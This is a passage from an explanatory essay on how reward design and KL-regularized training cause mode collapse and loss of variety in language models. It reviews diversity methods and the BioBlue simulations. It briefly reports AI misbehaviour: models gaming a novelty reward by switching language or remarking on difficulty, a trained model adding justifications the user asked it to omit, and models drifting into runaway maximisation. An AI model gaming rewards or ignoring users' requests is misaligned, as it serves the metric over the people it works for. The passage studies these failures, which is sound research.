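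To learn about lasting satisfaction, a designer would have to ask people to rate their satisfaction over a suitable period. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* suggests that a household robot could use occasional satisfaction ratings to learn which evening meals to choose as its owner's mood and needs change. A rating of the whole week includes the effect of eating soup every night, which separate ratings of each bowl might miss.

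People who rate an experience from memory tend to give extra weight to its best or worst moment and to its end. A holiday planner trained on such ratings might save its budget for the last day. The paper leaves open whether an agent should optimize for the experience people remember or the one they had at the time, but argues that the reward model has to represent the bias in either case.

### When a simple reward is good enough

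Ignoring history is easiest to justify when episodes are short. A player that chooses one song for each new visitor should always choose A, because every play is fresh. Over two plays, repeating A gives a total of 15 and alternating gives 18. Over twenty plays, the totals are 105 and 180. The visits must also be far enough apart for the listener to recover, because clearing the record of past plays each morning does not restore the listener's interest.

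Memoryless rewards are also easier to learn. In the robot-arm tasks, the more complicated transformer scored only slightly higher than the memoryless model, 75 against 73. In the hardest maze, agents trained with the recurrent model scored 0, while those trained with the memoryless model scored about 6. A model with memory can overfit a small dataset more easily, and in some tasks the history contains nothing useful. But even a perfectly trained memoryless model would be wrong about the alternating listener.

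Frequent retraining can make up for a missing memory if it is fast enough. Suppose the designer retrains the music player after every n plays, using only the latest ratings, and occasional test plays show what the other song is worth when fresh. After a run of A, its average rating is low and B looks better, so the next player repeats B. After a run of B, the designer's data favour A again. Ignoring the test plays, the listener's average is

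4.5 + 4.5/n.

Retraining after every two plays gives 6.75, the same as choosing by coin toss. Retraining after every five gives 5.4, and after every twenty about 4.7. Repeating A without ever retraining gives 5, so retraining helps only if it happens more often than once every nine plays.

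## Language models rewarded one answer at a time

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text and then refine it with rewards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and adjust the language model until its answers score higher. The reward model's input is one prompt and one answer. If a hundred people ask for a metaphor about time and all of them get "time is a river", the hundredth answer scores as much as the first. The state omits the history of earlier answers, just as the music player's state omitted the last song.

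Someone who asks only once loses nothing, but people who ask repeatedly do, as do groups who would gain from hearing different ideas. The model usually has no record of its answers in other conversations, so it can't alternate between them. Like the player without memory, it can vary its answers only by choosing at random, so the variety depends on how it spreads probability across the possible answers.

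### Why training favours one answer

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 80% of its answers and to a thief in 20%, and the reward model gives the river 1.0 and the thief 1.1. As with songs that each have a fixed reward, the model maximizes expected reward by always giving the higher-scoring answer, here the thief. If both metaphors score 1.0, every mixture has the same expected reward. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that always giving one of several tied answers is then one optimal solution, although ideally tied answers would be equally likely. Researchers call this narrowing to one answer mode collapse.

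Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy is then

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward. The odds between two answers are therefore the original odds multiplied by e raised to their difference in reward divided by β. For the two metaphors, this gives:

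| β | Thief's share if the rewards are equal | Thief's share if it earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 99.98% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with β = 0.001, a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by more than 10⁴³. A strong enough KL penalty would prevent this, but would also keep the model close to the original, which gives worse answers.

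*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. The river in the last row keeps only 0.02%, so a person would have to ask about 5,000 times to expect to see it once.

The middle column shows that when two answers have equal rewards, the penalty preserves their original odds at any value of β. This case is common in mathematics, where every correct answer typically earns 1. The penalty therefore doesn't make an unusual correct answer any more likely relative to a common one, even if the model starts out strongly favoring the common one.

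In practice, training can narrow the answers further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Two papers offer possible explanations for this extra narrowing. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ideal result is the original model with its wrong answers removed, but if the network cannot represent that exactly, training with a weak penalty can push it towards fewer and fewer correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising expected reward, a pressure that the penalty opposes but does not remove.

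### Raters who prefer the typical

So far the tied answers really were tied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings rarely leave them so, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model a rating as

r(y) = true quality + α · log π₀(y),

so that a positive α gives a bonus to answers that the original model finds likely.

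The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public dataset whose raters scored both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. More typical text may also be clearer, so some of this preference could reflect real quality that the correctness score doesn't measure.

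The bonus changes the middle column of the table. Among answers of equal true quality, the best policy raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and odds of 4 to 1 for the river become 16 to 1. If β falls to 0.02, the power is 6 and the odds become 4,096 to 1. A perfectly accurate reward model would have the same effect, because it would reproduce the raters' taste.

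Ratings explain only part of the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, using a score of 100% minus the average similarity between answers. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers) and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the fall therefore came before preference training.

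Imitation does not always reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's outputs can be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the fixed markers around each turn of a chat narrow a model's answers, even at a high temperature setting, which makes its choices more random.

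Raising the temperature adds little variety when a model strongly favours one option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for an even choice among several options. More than 94% of calls produced the same option. In some cases the odds in favour of the top option were above a million to one, and doubling the temperature would still leave them at about a thousand to one.

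### How alike the answers are

The largest study of this problem is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. To compare answers, they used a program to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from one company produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

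They also asked 25 people to judge each answer in a set. Reward models matched people's judgments less well when answers were similar in overall quality but individuals disagreed about them. A single score per answer averages out these disagreements, as it did for the soup that hungry and sated people rated differently.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but describe this only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, propose a fairer comparison, between answers to the same request that use different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61%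 of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The effect is therefore real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics. Of the 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% included a river. The others included sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and candles, though many of these came from five models that offered several metaphors instead of one. Time was among the least varied topics, so that percentage overstates the lack of variety in general. Across all topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the earlier result.

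Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river is an old metaphor, and people given the same request might also favour it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from language models. Comparing successive versions of one model gives better evidence that training reduced variety, because the model's earlier output provides the baseline.

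### Asking for several answers at once

A user can recover some of the lost variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with a probability for each. They argue that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. A simpler reason a list helps is that the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, where they serve the same purpose as the record of the last song.

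People rated the variety of pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list, while most of the improvement for poems and stories came from the probabilities. Asking for five answers at once lowered their quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models, and quality fell further if the list was too long. After preference training, the 70-billion-parameter model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with this method, but less than a quarter when asked for one poem at a time. Much of the variety was evidently still in the model, but ordinary requests no longer produced it.

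Rewording a request for a single answer has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models, for example, to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would say. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The new wording may have changed how the models expressed ideas more than which ideas they used.

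### Choosing rare answers for training

Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, changes which examples the model learns from. Standard preference training contrasts the best answer with the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues instead proceed as follows:

1. Sample many answers to the same prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put answers close to the top score in a good group and those close to the bottom in a bad group.
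3. Pick the most unusual answer in the good group and the most ordinary one in the bad group.
4. Train the model to prefer the first to the second.

The designer chooses how to measure how unusual an answer is. Options include the probability the model assigns to the answer, the rarity of its words within the group, and another language model's judgment.

In one test, models had to invent 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Averaged over the three attributes, the number of different entries was 24% of the number of valid answers. Standard preference training on freshly generated answers cut this share to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54% with similar quality.

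Increasing variety lowered quality more in a test with one-paragraph stories. Standard preference training produced 708 different words and a quality score of 0.164. Widening the groups to cover 30% of the range of scores raised the number of different words to 814 and lowered the quality score to 0.160. Widening them to 50% raised the number to 921 but lowered the score to 0.153, below the untrained model's 0.161.

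### Rewarding answers that differ from their siblings

Another approach changes the reward itself. Common training methods already generate a group of answers to each prompt, so a program can compare each answer with its siblings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their version DARLING. Its reward is

quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning.

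Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so a quality score of 0.9 becomes a reward of 0.6. A joke that differs from all the others keeps its full score, so a weaker joke with a quality score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7.

An answer differs from a sibling whenever the sibling uses the other metaphor, so if p is the thief's share of the answers, the expected reward is 1.0 × p for the river and 1.1 × (1 − p) for the thief. The two are equal when p is about 52%, and above that the river has the higher expected reward. The reward for an answer falls as it becomes common, as in the game that balanced two songs by occupancy, but here the count is of other answers to the same prompt.

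The table compares versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO is a standard algorithm that rewards only quality. The first column is the rate at which a language model acting as judge preferred the answers in a general test, and the second counts answers with different meanings in a test of novelty:

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 31.9% | 5.28 |
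| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING improved quality as well as variety, which Li and colleagues attribute to wider exploration during training. It also required removing GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards within each group, because the rescaling magnifies small, unreliable differences between answers of similar quality. With the rescaling left on, DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

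In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted the name of one shop for a leather wallet and asked the model not to explain its thinking. The original 70-billion-parameter model replied "Amazon" all four times. The trained model named three different shops across four replies, but it added a long justification each time, despite the user's request.

The measure of difference is the weak point. When Li and colleagues counted unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, models working on mathematical problems often earned the reward by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was, which the measure counted as new answers. Their accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% of models trained on quality alone. A classifier trained to recognise equivalent answers avoided the problem in these tests, but it has to suit the task. For mathematics, Li and colleagues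 had to train a new one on labels from another language model.

GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of each good answer in proportion to how unlikely it was under the original model, without comparing answers with each other. The best policy then makes all good answers equally likely. With β = 0.1, the bonus for the thief would be about 0.14. In the test with 1 and 2, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers almost equally often. But the method counts each wording separately, so a thousand wordings of the river metaphor would count as a thousand good answers, and making all wordings equally likely need not make all ideas equally likely. On requests for creative writing, the method increased the number of functionally different answers from about 4.0 to between 4.1 and 4.6, but a measure of difference in meaning did not rise.

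*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads to shares proportional to reward. The shares for the thief and the river are again about 52% and 48%.

### Scoring the group as a whole

Pass@k training, which a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues studied for mathematical reasoning, rewards a group of k attempts if at least one is correct. Suppose a problem has two possible methods. The first works with probability 60%, and the second works whenever the first does not. A model that always tries the first method succeeds 60% of the time, whether it has one attempt or two. A model that picks the first method with probability 60% on each attempt, and the second otherwise, succeeds 52% of the time with one attempt and 76% with two. This second model therefore earns more reward than the first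 when attempts are rewarded in pairs, but less when they are rewarded individually.

A group reward of this kind encourages variety only as a way to find a correct answer. Once each attempt is sure to succeed, using more than one method does not increase the reward, so it would not help someone who wanted different metaphors. Li and colleagues use the same quantity to test for variety rather than as a reward. In four mathematical competitions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING had a success rate of 26.9% with one attempt and 61.0% with 128, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% when trained with GRPO. The user still needs a way to tell which of the 128 attempts is correct.

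If the designer knows the right proportions, the reward can use them directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often each outcome occurs in a batch of answers and rewards the model for matching a target distribution. This works for a die roll, or for a simulated survey with real responses to match, but not for metaphors about time, because there is no agreed proportion that should mention rivers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) builds the target from the rewards of the answers in the group, so the designer doesn't have to supply it. However, that target covers only answers the model has already produced, so it can't encourage ideas the model never tries.

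These rewards all depend on answers that the model generated at the same time, and not on their order. They fit a preference for variety across many conversations, but they don't represent a preference that recovers with time, such as a user's wish to see the river metaphor again next month but not tomorrow.

### Keeping two needs in balance for a hundred steps

A language model can also be given rewards that depend on past events in its instructions, without being trained on them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, control simple simulations. Each model played each simulation ten times, for 100 steps each time. At each step, the model received the rules, the full record of earlier moves and rewards, and the current levels, and replied with one or two numbers.

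Two of the simulations involved internal needs. The model chose how much to consume, and random changes moved the level of each need up or down. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If a level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance, including the first 10, so it lost 110 points when a level was 11 above the target. With one need, both models kept the level near the target in most runs and correctly consumed nothing when they needed to wait. With two independent needs, both models sometimes pushed one level far beyond its target, usually after a period of sensible play.

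In one run with GPT-4o mini, the second need was 5 above its target at step 8:

| Step | Amount consumed for the second need | Level above target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 33 | 25 | 354 |
| 34 | 30 | 381 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At step 99, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for the excess. It kept the first need within 10 of its target throughout these steps.

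Another simulation used diminishing returns. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between two stocks, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each stock was the increase in its logarithm (to base 1.01), with a separate penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gradually moved from an even split to putting all 10 units into the first stock, which it did at every step from step 11 onward. By step 100 the stocks stood at 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 in the other stock. The imbalance penalty for that step alone was 460 points. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved performance but did not prevent all such failures.

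The reward in these simulations was right, and the models had all the information they needed. The failures are therefore different from those of a music player whose reward ignores repetition. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four explanations:

- **Self-imitation.** The models continue the pattern of their recent moves instead of responding to the current levels.
- **A habit of maximising.** When uncertain, they fall back on the assumption that more is better.
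- **Adding up objectives.** Their training may have combined several goals as a simple weighted sum, under which concentrating on one goal is often good enough.
- **Drift over long contexts.** Many similar steps may shift the models' internal activity towards more extreme behaviour.

The traces fit self-imitation best. The first model's consumption rose by exactly 5 at a time, and the second model's choices moved from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, until they reached 10 and 0. The models also succeeded when they had only one need to manage, which counts somewhat against the idea that they maximise by default. But a habit of maximising could start a pattern that self-imitation then continues. Running the simulations without the record of past moves would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a model can play well knowing only the current levels and the rules.

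Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected the traces to illustrate failures and do not report how often each type occurred. Some runs went well throughout. The two models are also far weaker than those of late 2026. The experiment therefore shows that such failures can happen but gives little evidence of how common they are in current systems.

### Repetitive work and the choice to avoid it

Repeating a move made the runaway models more likely to repeat it again, which is the opposite of how a bored agent behaves. Pihlakas and Kuriakose still compare the drift in their fourth explanation to human stress, boredom or fatigue, citing a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues as support. They suggest that models may have learned such patterns from human writing, but advise caution with these terms.

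A model's performance on a long, monotonous task could decline because it avoids repetition, imitates its own earlier output, or has trouble with long inputs. Letting it choose between a repetitive task and a varied one would give more direct evidence of avoidance, provided that the tasks were equally difficult and equally useful to the person asking. A model that picks the varied task before doing any work may be reproducing the common human opinion that repetitive work is dull. If it had something like satiation, its tendency to switch tasks would grow with each repetition and fade after a break. Neither result would show whether the model experiences anything.
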